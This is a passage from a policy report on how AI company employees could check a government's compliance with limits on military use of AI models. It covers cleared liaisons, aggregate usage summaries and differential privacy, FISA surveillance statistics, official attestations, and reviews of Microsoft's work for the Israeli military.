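The government would have to agree to the most important terms. The contract should state that checking compliance with the company's limits gives the liaison a need to know, and let her choose which logs to sample, including logs of requests that no classifier flagged. It should give her a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer to consult. It should attach the approved wording for good and bad findings and give officials a deadline, perhaps ten working days, to review anything more specific. If they missed the deadline, staff should learn that a report was waiting.

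The company could grant other terms by itself. Independent directors could appoint the liaison after consulting the safety staff, and only they could end her term early or cut her budget. She would have no role in selling to the government or in setting up its systems. The company could promise her an equivalent job afterwards, so that she need not fear that losing her access would end her career. It could also commit in advance to a specific response to an adverse statement, such as a meeting of the independent directors within a week.

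The Pentagon has reasons to resist, since a liaison who samples logs freely is one more person who could leak them, and officials might see her quarterly statement as pressure from a supplier during a war. They could address the risk of leaks by having her work only on government premises, and the concern about pressure by limiting her to agreed categories of misuse, so that she did not judge particular operations. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, where the companies could propose these terms.

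OpenAI has not published terms of this kind for its cleared researchers. Its uncleared staff could ask to see the exact words that a cleared colleague may use if she finds a breach. Those words would contain no secrets, because no breach would have happened yet. If neither the company nor the Pentagon can produce them, staff should not treat her silence as evidence that there has been no breach.

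## What aggregate usage summaries can and cannot show

With a usage summary, staff receive figures in a format that officials approved in advance, so they do not have to interpret a liaison's guarded opinion. But whoever compiles the summary decides what to count, how to group it and how precisely to report it, and each of these choices can hide a violation.

### From logs to a released table

To produce a usage summary, the platform operator first logs the time, account, prompt and answer for each request, along with any refusal or alarm. A program then sorts the requests into categories such as translation, coding or logistics. If the operator erases the text when a session ends, the program has to label each request before then and keep only the label.

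Next, the operator drops or merges categories with very few requests or users, because a row with three users could expose a small team. It may make the remaining counts less precise by adding a random number to each or reporting only a range, such as 0 to 999. Finally, an official with declassification authority decides whether the table may leave the classified network.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that automates the sorting of conversations. An AI model first notes the topic of each conversation. The system then turns these notes into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and groups the notes whose embeddings are close. Finally, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary without private details.

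Clio sorts conversations without anyone choosing the categories in advance, so it can find uses that a table with fixed headings might miss. For example, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories 94 percent of the time. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so ten million would cost about $5,000 at the same rate.

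The study covered individual users of Claude's website and left out business customers, so it set no precedent for examining government use. Its privacy rules could also hide mass surveillance on a classified network. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and mass surveillance takes many requests but may take very few people. If four analysts sent 200,000 requests to trace Americans' movements, the minimum number of accounts could remove the whole group from the table.

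Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries, but they offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how to extract private information from such summaries, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for these leaks. A security official could reasonably cite both in refusing to release Clio's descriptions of classified work.

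Newer systems try to provide the missing guarantee with differential privacy, which limits how much a published result may depend on any one record. In its simplest form, if two sets of records differ by a single conversation, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. Here e is about 2.718, and the operator chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate figures.

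*Urania* (2025) introduced the first system to summarise chatbot conversations under this rule. It describes each group using only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a method similar to Urania's for comparison. In that method, the model that writes the description sees the approved keywords and an inexact group size, but never the conversations. *CALLIOPE* (October 2026) does not use embeddings. A model picks keywords from each conversation, a program counts them, and a model proposes topics based on the most common ones.

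These methods would be easier to defend to a security official than Clio's free-form descriptions. However, they protect privacy by leaving out whatever is rare, which may include a prohibited use.

### Why agencies keep totals secret

A total can reveal an operation even if every request in it stays secret. If translation requests from one command tripled in a week, a foreign intelligence service might guess where the military was about to act. It could also work out Cyber Command's figures by subtraction if one table covered every command and another covered all except Cyber Command.

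Twitter spent nine years in court over totals of this kind. In 2014 the government agreed to let internet companies publish how many national security demands for user data they had received, but only in wide bands. The Star's *US court says Twitter can’t disclose FBI demands for user info* (2023) describes bands of 1,000 that began at zero, so a company could not say that it had received none. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) describes a narrower band of 0 to 499 for national security letters, so a company that received 20 letters would report the same band as one that received 498.

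Twitter wanted to report its figures for the second half of 2013 in steps of 25. The FBI decided the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* in March 2023, even though it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the disclosure risked making adversaries aware of "what is being surveilled and what is not being surveilled", according to Fortune (2023). For example, a spy might infer from a low figure for one service that it was safer to use.

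The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to national security claims. AI staff would have a weaker case than Twitter did, because Twitter wanted to publish the number of demands it had received, while AI staff would be asking for a customer's records of its own activity.

### What a single count can hide

Suppose analysts send 10 million requests in a quarter. A classifier catches 90 percent of prohibited requests (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted ones (its false-positive rate). If no requests are prohibited, the classifier raises about 10,000 flags. If 1,000 are prohibited, it catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 permitted requests, about 10,900 flags in total. If the usage summary reports flags in bands of 1,000, both totals fall between 10,000 and 10,999, so the two quarters look identical.

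The real counts would vary by chance by about 100 either way, so a clean quarter could fall just short of 10,000 and be reported in the band below. Staff could learn little from the change of band, because it would depend on where the boundary happened to be.

Even with exact figures, staff could detect the violations from the total number of flags only if they knew the classifier's error rate almost exactly. Chance alone would almost never add 900 flags, but a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.109 percent would, and a software update or a new type of permitted work could easily cause a change that small.

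The random noise needed to hide a whole operation, as officials want, could also hide the 900 extra flags. With ε set to 1, the usual method of hiding a single request changes a count by about one on average. An operation might involve 1,000 requests, and hiding any 1,000 requests equally well takes noise of about 1,000 on average.

The guarantee also limits how much staff can learn. If ε is 1 for any group of 1,000 requests, no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with those requests as without them. A researcher who began with a 10 percent estimate that a violation involving those requests had occurred could not end above 23 percent, whatever the figure was. Figures from several quarters, each with fresh noise, could gradually expose both long-running violations and the long-running operations that the guarantee is meant to hide.

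### The American surveillance statistics

The nearest American precedent for a usage summary is the annual surveillance report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. ODNI published the thirteenth edition in April 2026. Much of it concerns Section 702 of FISA, under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, and FBI agents can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address.

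The law did not originally require the FBI to report these searches. The director declassified the figures anyway and first included them in the report for 2021, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). That first count included every search, even repeated uses of the same term. A year later the FBI began counting each distinct term once. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* for 2022 gives both counts.

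| Period | Every search | Distinct terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 to November 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| December 2020 to November 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |

For the same searches in 2022, the new method gave a count about 42 percent lower than the old one. Most of the drop from 2021 was still real, because the count fell by 94 percent under the old method and 96 percent under the new one. About 1.9 million of the searches in the 2021 figures came from a single investigation into foreign hackers. The FBI had also changed its systems so that agents no longer searched this data by default.

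ODNI (2023) said it had changed the method in response to feedback and to match how other agencies count. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that the new count leaves out repeat searches. That count therefore treats one search for a person the same as a hundred, but the old one could not show how many different terms agents had used.

Neither method counts people, so one American with several phone numbers and email addresses might account for ten terms. The FBI runs searches in batches, and if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The NSA counts the terms that its lawyers approve for searching the contents of messages, whether or not analysts use them. In 2022 the agency discovered errors in its earlier figures and raised its total for 2018 from 9,707 to 13,892.

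Readers can allow for these quirks because ODNI explains them, but not for searches that nobody counted. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents search for Americans without recording the searches, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The center concludes that the true total for 2024 is probably unknowable. Citing press accounts of a still-classified court opinion, it adds that the FBI later used a similar tool, as did the NSA and CIA, so the 2025 figures are incomplete too. The American Prospect, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer their tools.

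Shortly before these accounts appeared, the government advertised a 94 percent drop in FBI searches between 2022 and 2025 in a fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026). Much of the drop may be genuine, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025), the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that searches breaking the rules had fallen substantially. But a reader of the fact sheet could not have known that any searches were missing from the count. A summary of AI use would have the same weakness if some requests reached the model through software that did not log them.

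### How categories can hide a disputed use

Even a complete log does not show what counts as a violation, because under a contract for all lawful purposes that depends largely on how the government reads the law. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so surveillance that officials consider lawful and have authorised does not breach it. If analysts ran 50,000 requests on purchased location records and government lawyers had approved the practice, the summary could honestly report zero violations.

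Some of those requests might breach OpenAI's March 2026 contract language, but whoever fills in the table would have to decide whether a single query counts as "tracking".

Categories of purpose are no better if they are too broad. "Intelligence analysis" could cover both translating a foreign general's speech, which few staff would object to, and reconstructing an American protester's movements, which many would. If analysts switched 1,000 requests from the first task to the second, the category's total would stay the same. An official could therefore avoid drawing attention to the second task without falsifying anything.

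Staff would learn more from categories that describe facts than from categories that require a legal judgement. A program could record whether a request contained location data, whether it concerned people in the United States, and whether the answer named someone as a possible target. A researcher could then apply her own view of the contract to the figures. The labels would still miss facts that do not appear in the prompt, such as whether the agency bought the data or obtained it with a warrant.

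### What the inventory rules require

Civilian agencies already publish descriptions like this. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to list their uses of AI each year. For each system, an agency describes the problem it is meant to solve and what it produces, names the vendor, and states whether personal information is involved. For systems with a high impact on people, the agency must also state whether anyone has tested the system beforehand or reviewed it independently. Agencies may withhold some entries from the public, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

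The 2025 inventories contain about 3,600 uses, roughly double the previous year's 1,757, according to figures in Government Executive (2026). None is a classified military use, because OMB exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from the inventory and tells all other agencies to leave out AI in national security systems. The Pentagon must disclose when it waives certain safeguards for high-impact AI, but those safeguards apply only to systems outside national security.

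In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office described its work on an internal inventory that would follow the requirements for other agencies (CDAO, 2024). The office was acting partly under NSM-25, a national security memorandum from the Biden administration. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and the guidance based on it in NSPM-11. He also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, due by 3 September 2026, that would include "reporting requirements" and follow the civilian rules where appropriate. NSPM-11 does not specify who would receive the reports, and it gives neither the public nor the companies a right to see them.

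An inventory would show staff which uses exist but not how often they occur. When an agency withholds an entry for which it has waived a safeguard, OMB still requires it to count that entry in a published total. That rule would be worth copying in a summary of classified use, which could give the number of categories that officials had removed so that staff would at least know how much was missing.

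### What trends and sudden jumps can reveal

A summary can be useful without proving a violation, because it may lead people to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. In 2025 the FBI ran 1,081 searches for Americans to meet its duties to disclose evidence in court cases, up from 113 the year before. ODNI explained that such searches vary with the number and type of cases. The number of Americans' identities that the NSA revealed to other agencies on request also rose, nearly doubling to 24,487, and ODNI attributed the increase to a single report on foreign hackers. The figures gave ODNI a reason to explain both increases, and its explanations may be correct.

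New categories can be just as revealing. For 2025, ODNI reported for the first time how many of the FBI's 7,413 search terms were used mainly to protect the person concerned (786) and how many related to the target or subject of an investigation (3,934). About 2,700 fell in neither group, partly because the FBI began tracking these categories a month late and left out tests and uncertain cases, but a member of Congress could still ask who the remaining people were.

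Published figures also let readers dispute official descriptions of them. ODNI wrote that the FBI's total had "increased slightly" from 5,518, but the rise was 34 percent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, presented the increase as a reversal of years of decline.

AI staff might be better at reading such signs than the officials who compile the table, because they know how the model behaves. If refusals fell from 2 percent of requests to 0.1 percent in a month without a new model, staff could ask whether someone had removed a filter or found a way around it. They could also ask about a new category for location data that grew quickly each quarter. But officials may decline to answer. ODNI warns that it often cannot explain a change without revealing sensitive information.

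### The summary that would tell staff most

Staff can learn more from proportions than from totals, and proportions can reveal less about operations. Suppose cleared reviewers draw 500 flagged requests at random each quarter and report how many crossed one of the company's limits. The table applies this method to the earlier example and adds a quarter with only 20 prohibited requests.

| What the summary reports | No prohibited requests | 20 prohibited requests | 1,000 prohibited requests |
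|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, in bands of 1,000 | 10,000–10,999 | 10,000–10,999 | 10,000–10,999 |
| Flags, exact count | about 10,000 | about 10,018 | about 10,899 |
| Breaches among 500 reviewed flags | 0 | about 1 | about 41 |

The last row clearly distinguishes the first case from the third without disclosing how many requests the military made. If the reviewers recognised only a quarter of the 41 breaches in the sample, they would still find about 10. The method is much less reliable at detecting rare misuse. With 20 prohibited requests, there is about a 40 percent chance that the sample contains none. A summary could therefore expose mass surveillance more reliably than a single unlawful strike.

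Reviewing flags cannot reveal kinds of misuse that the classifier never flags, so the summary would also need to report how many staged violations the classifier caught.

The best summary would cover all agencies and commands together, so that no single operation stood out, and would come out every quarter after a delay of perhaps three months. It would contain:

- the share of reviewed flags that crossed each limit, with the size of the sample and the result of the staged tests;
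- a yes or no answer for each of about ten factual categories, such as whether more than 1,000 requests used purchased data about Americans;
- the percentage of requests that the model refused, and how it had changed since the previous quarter;
- the share of all traffic that the logs covered, and the number of categories that officials withheld;
- any change in the counting rules, with figures under both the old and new rules for at least a year.

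The operator should merge small categories into larger ones instead of deleting them, and should not apply a minimum number of accounts to the yes-or-no answers. Otherwise the four analysts with 200,000 requests would still go unnoticed.

If a "yes" on purchased data covered every agency for a whole quarter, it would not show who used the data or against whom. The published OpenAI contract also already mentions such data, which weakens the objection officials might raise that a "yes" reveals an intelligence method. The delay from quarterly reporting would make the summary less useful to an adversary following an operation, but staff would also learn of a violation later.

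As with the liaison's statements, officials should approve both possible answers to every question before the quarter begins.

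## How far a government's statement of compliance can be relied on

An attestation gives staff only a sentence or two, without the figures they could question in a usage summary. Staff have to judge it by its wording, how much its author could have known, and what the author would lose if it proved false.

### Three things an official can attest to

An official may attest only that a rule exists, not that people follow it. The statement "Pentagon policy forbids analysts to use this model to track Americans" would be true even if analysts broke the policy every day.

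An official can attest that people followed the rule: "Between 1 July and 30 September, nobody at these six commands used the model to track Americans." This is a claim about what happened, so it is only as reliable as the search for violations behind it.

The official who makes the statement can also take personal responsibility for it by signing it, describing what she checked and accepting the consequences if she is wrong. Having to sign gives her a reason to check that the statement is true, though her signature adds no information about the model.

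### The affirmation about intelligence agencies

The Pentagon's best-known assurance to an AI company is that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services. This assurance only states a rule. It names no official, and OpenAI relayed it on 2 March 2026 in its own words, separately from the contract language it quoted.

Sam Altman posted that work for these agencies would need "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), while OpenAI's website says it would need "a new agreement". Amending a contract is usually easier than negotiating a new one, and an employee could not tell which version was right without reading the contract.

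The Intercept could not establish whether the contract contains the exclusion. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, doubted that it does, because the exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said the parties would have put a real restriction in the contract, not a tweet. Both were judging from public statements, and Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

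OpenAI left the exclusion out of several later accounts of its Pentagon work. In a letter of 12 May to the human rights group Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed its three red lines but did not mention the intelligence agencies. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026), a post of 8 July, lists the same three restrictions. In the principles published with it, OpenAI does not rule out intelligence operations as a category, and accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The exclusion may still be in force, since OpenAI never counted it among its red lines and so would not necessarily list it with them. But the affirmation had no end date and none of these documents renews it, so staff cannot tell whether it still applies.

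Even if the agencies have not used OpenAI's models, the promise may not be the reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current OpenAI models. The White House has approved $9 billion for more chips, though Congress still has to agree. Compliance during the shortage would not show that the agencies will keep the promise once they have enough chips.

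What counts as use is also unclear. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces to an executive order of 2 June. The deputy director did not name the participating companies. If OpenAI is one of them, NSA staff could be running its models every day, and the company could still reasonably say that testing is not the kind of use the Pentagon disclaimed.

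An executive who relays a rule can also get it wrong. When someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercial data at scale, she replied that the department had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the department collecting such data. In 2021, the *New York Times* had reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' location data, and the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

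### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, journalists tried to check a statement about OpenAI's contract against the documents but could not determine what the contract said. They had sued for the Pentagon's AI agreements, asking only for final, executed versions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes what happened next.

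The government released an updated OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. Nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

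The reporters asked whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the reporters had the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after they had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised to explain fully how officials had come to release and confirm it, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct document would follow, but gave no definite date. No published report indicates that the Pentagon had released the final text by late November.

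OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and took it out after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI. If the clause had taken effect on 6 February and a later version had replaced it, Bliss's statement would still be true but Evans's would be false.

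The denials may well be correct. Offices sometimes misfile drafts, and the final text would expose Evans if he had lied. OpenAI had also written in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. The released document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not proof that OpenAI agreed to it. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, which might help, but the government blacked out all of its text.

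The government's lawyer gave a firm answer about the wording of a contract and took it back the same day. Wording should be among the easiest things for an official to attest to, because one signed copy settles the matter. OpenAI could dispute the answer because it had its own copy of the contract. Anthropic has no copy of the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so it could not have corrected a similar mistake about how the Pentagon used the model.

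### Rendition flights through Diego Garcia

After the OpenAI deal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that secret agreements and technical assurances had "never been enough" to restrain surveillance agencies. Governments have also relied on American assurances about secret operations, and a British case shows that such an assurance can fail even when the official giving it may believe it.

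Diego Garcia is a British island in the Indian Ocean with a large American base. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA secretly flew terrorism suspects between countries outside ordinary legal process, a practice called extraordinary rendition. When members of Parliament asked whether such flights had used British territory, ministers relied on American assurances that none had.

On 21 February 2008 the foreign secretary, David Miliband, told the House of Commons that this was wrong. Two American planes, each carrying one prisoner, had refuelled on Diego Garcia in 2002. The Americans had found the flights in a new search of their records and told Britain. Miliband attributed the earlier answer to an error in the previous search. Michael Hayden, by then director of the CIA, told his staff that the agency had supplied the old information in good faith.

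The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the false assurances deplorable because they had led ministers to mislead Parliament. Miliband asked Washington specifically about a list of flights that had raised suspicion. In July the Americans answered that, since the attacks, no other intelligence flight had landed on British territory with a detainee aboard. Britain could do little to check this answer. A decade later, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found the surviving flight records for Diego Garcia too patchy to rely on.

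Nobody has shown that the original assurance was a lie, but a false statement misleads its reader whether or not the author knows it is false. Suppose again that a researcher puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent, and that officials always give a clean statement when there was none. If the officials are honest but their search would find only 30 percent of violations, a clean statement lowers her estimate to about 7 percent. If their search would find 90 percent, it lowers her estimate to about 1 percent. If half of the officials who find a violation in that better search sign a clean statement anyway, her estimate falls only to about 6 percent. A clean statement from an honest official with poor records can therefore reassure her less than one from a careful office where half of those who find a violation would lie. Staff should ask how thorough the search was as well as whether the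 signer is honest.

### Written assurances from recipients of American weapons

In February 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 20. It required countries that received American weapons to promise in writing that they would follow international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and would not arbitrarily block US-supported humanitarian aid. The State Department had to decide whether each promise was "credible and reliable" and, with the Pentagon, report to Congress.

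The report of 10 May 2024 covered seven countries in armed conflict, among them Israel and Ukraine. In it, American officials found it "reasonable to assess" that since October 2023 Israel had sometimes used American weapons in ways that broke its legal obligations or fell short of best practice for protecting civilians. They still accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, so weapons transfers could continue. They wrote that they lacked complete information about particular strikes, partly because Israel had not shared it.

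Because officials lacked the information to link specific weapons to specific violations, they did not have to conclude that Israel had broken its promise. They also had a reason to accept the promise, since rejecting it could have forced them to suspend deliveries to an ally. An AI company's managers would have a similar reason to accept an attestation if rejecting it meant losing the Pentagon as a customer. Staff should therefore know in advance which findings or missing records would lead their company to reject one.

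The exercise still had some value because it gave Congress and the public a written judgement that they could dispute. Stacy Gilbert, a State Department official who had worked on the report, resigned over its separate conclusion that Israel was not restricting American aid. She considered that conclusion plainly false. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025, which ended the requirement for further reports.

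### The factors in Othman

Courts have also had to decide when one state may rely on another's promise. Britain wanted to deport Omar Othman, a cleric better known as Abu Qatada, to Jordan, where he said he would face torture. Jordan had promised in writing to treat him humanely. In *Othman v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that a promise alone is not enough and listed eleven factors for judging one. Three concern membership of the European Convention on Human Rights, protection against torture, and the person's earlier treatment. The other eight apply, with small changes, to the affirmation about intelligence agencies.

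| Factor | The affirmation about intelligence agencies |
|---|---|
| Can the people judging it read the terms? | Only in OpenAI's paraphrase |
| Is it specific? | Partly: it names the NSA as an example but does not define use |
| Who gave it, and can that person bind the government? | Unknown |
| Will lower levels of government follow it? | Unknown: a command might run requests for an intelligence agency |
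| Does the law already forbid the conduct? | Generally not, so staff depend on the promise itself |
| Has the government kept similar promises? | No public record for AI services |
| Can anyone verify it? | Perhaps OpenAI, if its records identify the users |
| Has an independent court examined it? | No |

The court accepted Jordan's promise about torture. The two governments had agreed detailed terms with approval at the highest levels, and a Jordanian human rights group would visit Othman in detention. The judges recognised that the group had limited experience but thought it could verify his treatment. They still blocked the deportation because of the risk that a Jordanian court would convict him on evidence obtained by torturing other people. Britain and Jordan then negotiated a treaty on that point, Britain deported him in 2013, and Jordanian courts acquitted him the following year.

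Monitors could visit Othman and ask how his jailers treated him. They could not do this for the subjects of the millions of requests a model handles, most of whom never learn that an analyst asked about them. Jordan also knew that breaking its word would damage its relations with Britain and make later deportations harder. An AI company has less leverage over a government, especially if a competitor is ready to replace it.

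### What a false statement costs an official

The best argument for attestations is that officials take more care when they can be punished. Under Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can be imprisoned, in most cases for up to five years. Military law also punishes service members who sign false official documents with intent to deceive. These laws would probably cover a signed statement about a Pentagon contract. Even without a prosecution, Congress, inspectors general and journalists can check a specific statement against later evidence.

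James Clapper's testimony shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper, then director of national intelligence and testifying under oath, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly", as The Intercept recalls. Within months, documents leaked by Edward Snowden proved this false. Wyden's question was so precise that Clapper could not easily explain his answer away, and he apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" reply. But only a leak exposed him, prosecutors never charged him, and he kept his post until January 2017.

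The criminal law also covers only deliberate falsehoods, so it would not have covered a faulty records search like the one behind the Diego Garcia assurance. The Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, belongs to the same executive branch as the Pentagon. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment to the government can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, but the Act does not let a contractor sue the government for making false statements to it.

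A senior officer may also find it hard to refuse to sign. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could report a serious abuse "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". If not, an officer asked to sign a false statement risks punishment for signing it and, more immediately, damage to their career for refusing.

### What would make an attestation informative

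Watchdog groups sued over Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology, and asked for an order to preserve its records. The Pentagon replied that it had already committed to keep them. Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued the order anyway on 23 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She acknowledged the Pentagon's assurances but was not satisfied that they protected documents held by MITRE, the contractor running the project, whose retention policies she had not seen. She also gave the Pentagon two days to confirm that it had sent the order to the relevant people.

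AI staff could look for gaps in the records behind an attestation. If analysts reach a model through Palantir or Amazon, a Pentagon official who searches only the department's own records might, in good faith, miss most of the use. An attestation should therefore list the systems the official checked and those she could not check.

A useful quarterly statement on the promise about intelligence agencies might read: "From 1 July to 30 September, no Pentagon intelligence agency sent requests to OpenAI's models under this agreement, and no other office did so on such an agency's behalf, except as listed below. My staff searched the account records of every hosting platform. Four percent of sessions had no surviving record." An annex would name the agencies and define what counts as a request.

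The words "except as listed below" let the official who signs the statement report noncompliance, rather than sign a false statement or none at all. As with a liaison's findings, the government should approve wording for likely exceptions in advance, such as "one agency, for less than a month, since stopped". Staff should be told if the signature is late.

The official who signs the statement should have authority over the records but no part in the operations, and the Pentagon should publish her name unless it has a security reason not to. A career official with protection from dismissal would be better placed to refuse to sign than an officer awaiting promotion. The contract should also require her to correct any error within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days after she learns of it, and to send the correction to everyone who received the original statement.

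Even a statement of this quality would be based on records that its readers cannot see. Because OpenAI runs its own models, its cleared employees might be able to compare the list of exceptions with the company's account records. A company without such records would need an outside reviewer with access to the platform's logs.

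## What cleared outside reviewers can establish and report

An outside reviewer can use the underlying records to check what officials and managers tell staff. The records she needs depend on whether she is reviewing the contract or the government's use of the model.

### The access each kind of review needs

To review a contract, a lawyer needs the signed agreement, every amendment and annex, and the policies it refers to. The company has a copy of the agreement, much of which is probably unclassified. She could find out whether the company may block a lawful request, or whether OpenAI's contract excludes the intelligence agencies. She could also have quickly settled the September dispute over whether OpenAI had agreed to supply models with "minimal refusal rates", though she could not find out what any analyst had done with a model.

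In March, OpenAI staff and outside analysts called for independent lawyers to read the company's full contract, but there is no public sign that OpenAI allowed it. The legal opinions that circulated that month dealt with the published language, and the lawyers whom reporters consulted later still relied on public statements. OpenAI may have arranged a private reading, but that would not have informed employees who never heard the result.

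A reviewer of use needs evidence of what happened, and some of it is easier to obtain than the prompts themselves.

| Records | What a reviewer could learn | Access she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, amendments and annexes | What the government may do, and whether the company may refuse | Consent of the company and probably the Pentagon; a clearance for any classified annex |
| Invoices, storage totals, staff emails | How much each customer uses, where, and what employees knew | Consent of the company; a clearance if the records reveal operations |
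| Account records, prompts and answers | Which office asked for what, and whether it broke a limit | A clearance, a need to know, and consent of whoever holds the logs |

Microsoft's two reviews of the Israeli military's use of its products show that a reviewer can learn a lot from business records alone, but can also easily overlook that information.

### Microsoft's first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. Internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, according to a later AP article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and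 AI Products*.

After employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to establish more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

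Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied, so its reviews did not cover either. An employee could reasonably have assumed that the reviewers had at least looked at what the military kept on Azure. Microsoft did not explain until September that it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation.

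*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released its report. The company also would not say whether the Israeli military had been consulted. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, including one fired over a protest, asked for the full report.

### The Guardian's report and the second review

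On 6 August the *Guardian* and two partner publications published a much more detailed account, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto a separate area of Azure, after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

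Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of such surveillance, "including through the external review it commissioned". Managers were now citing a review that had found no problems to answer a more specific allegation, about conduct the review had not detected. The Israeli military thanked Microsoft for its cybersecurity help but denied that the company had worked with it on "the storage or processing of data".

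On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, for a second review. Less than six weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the company had disabled specified subscriptions and services.

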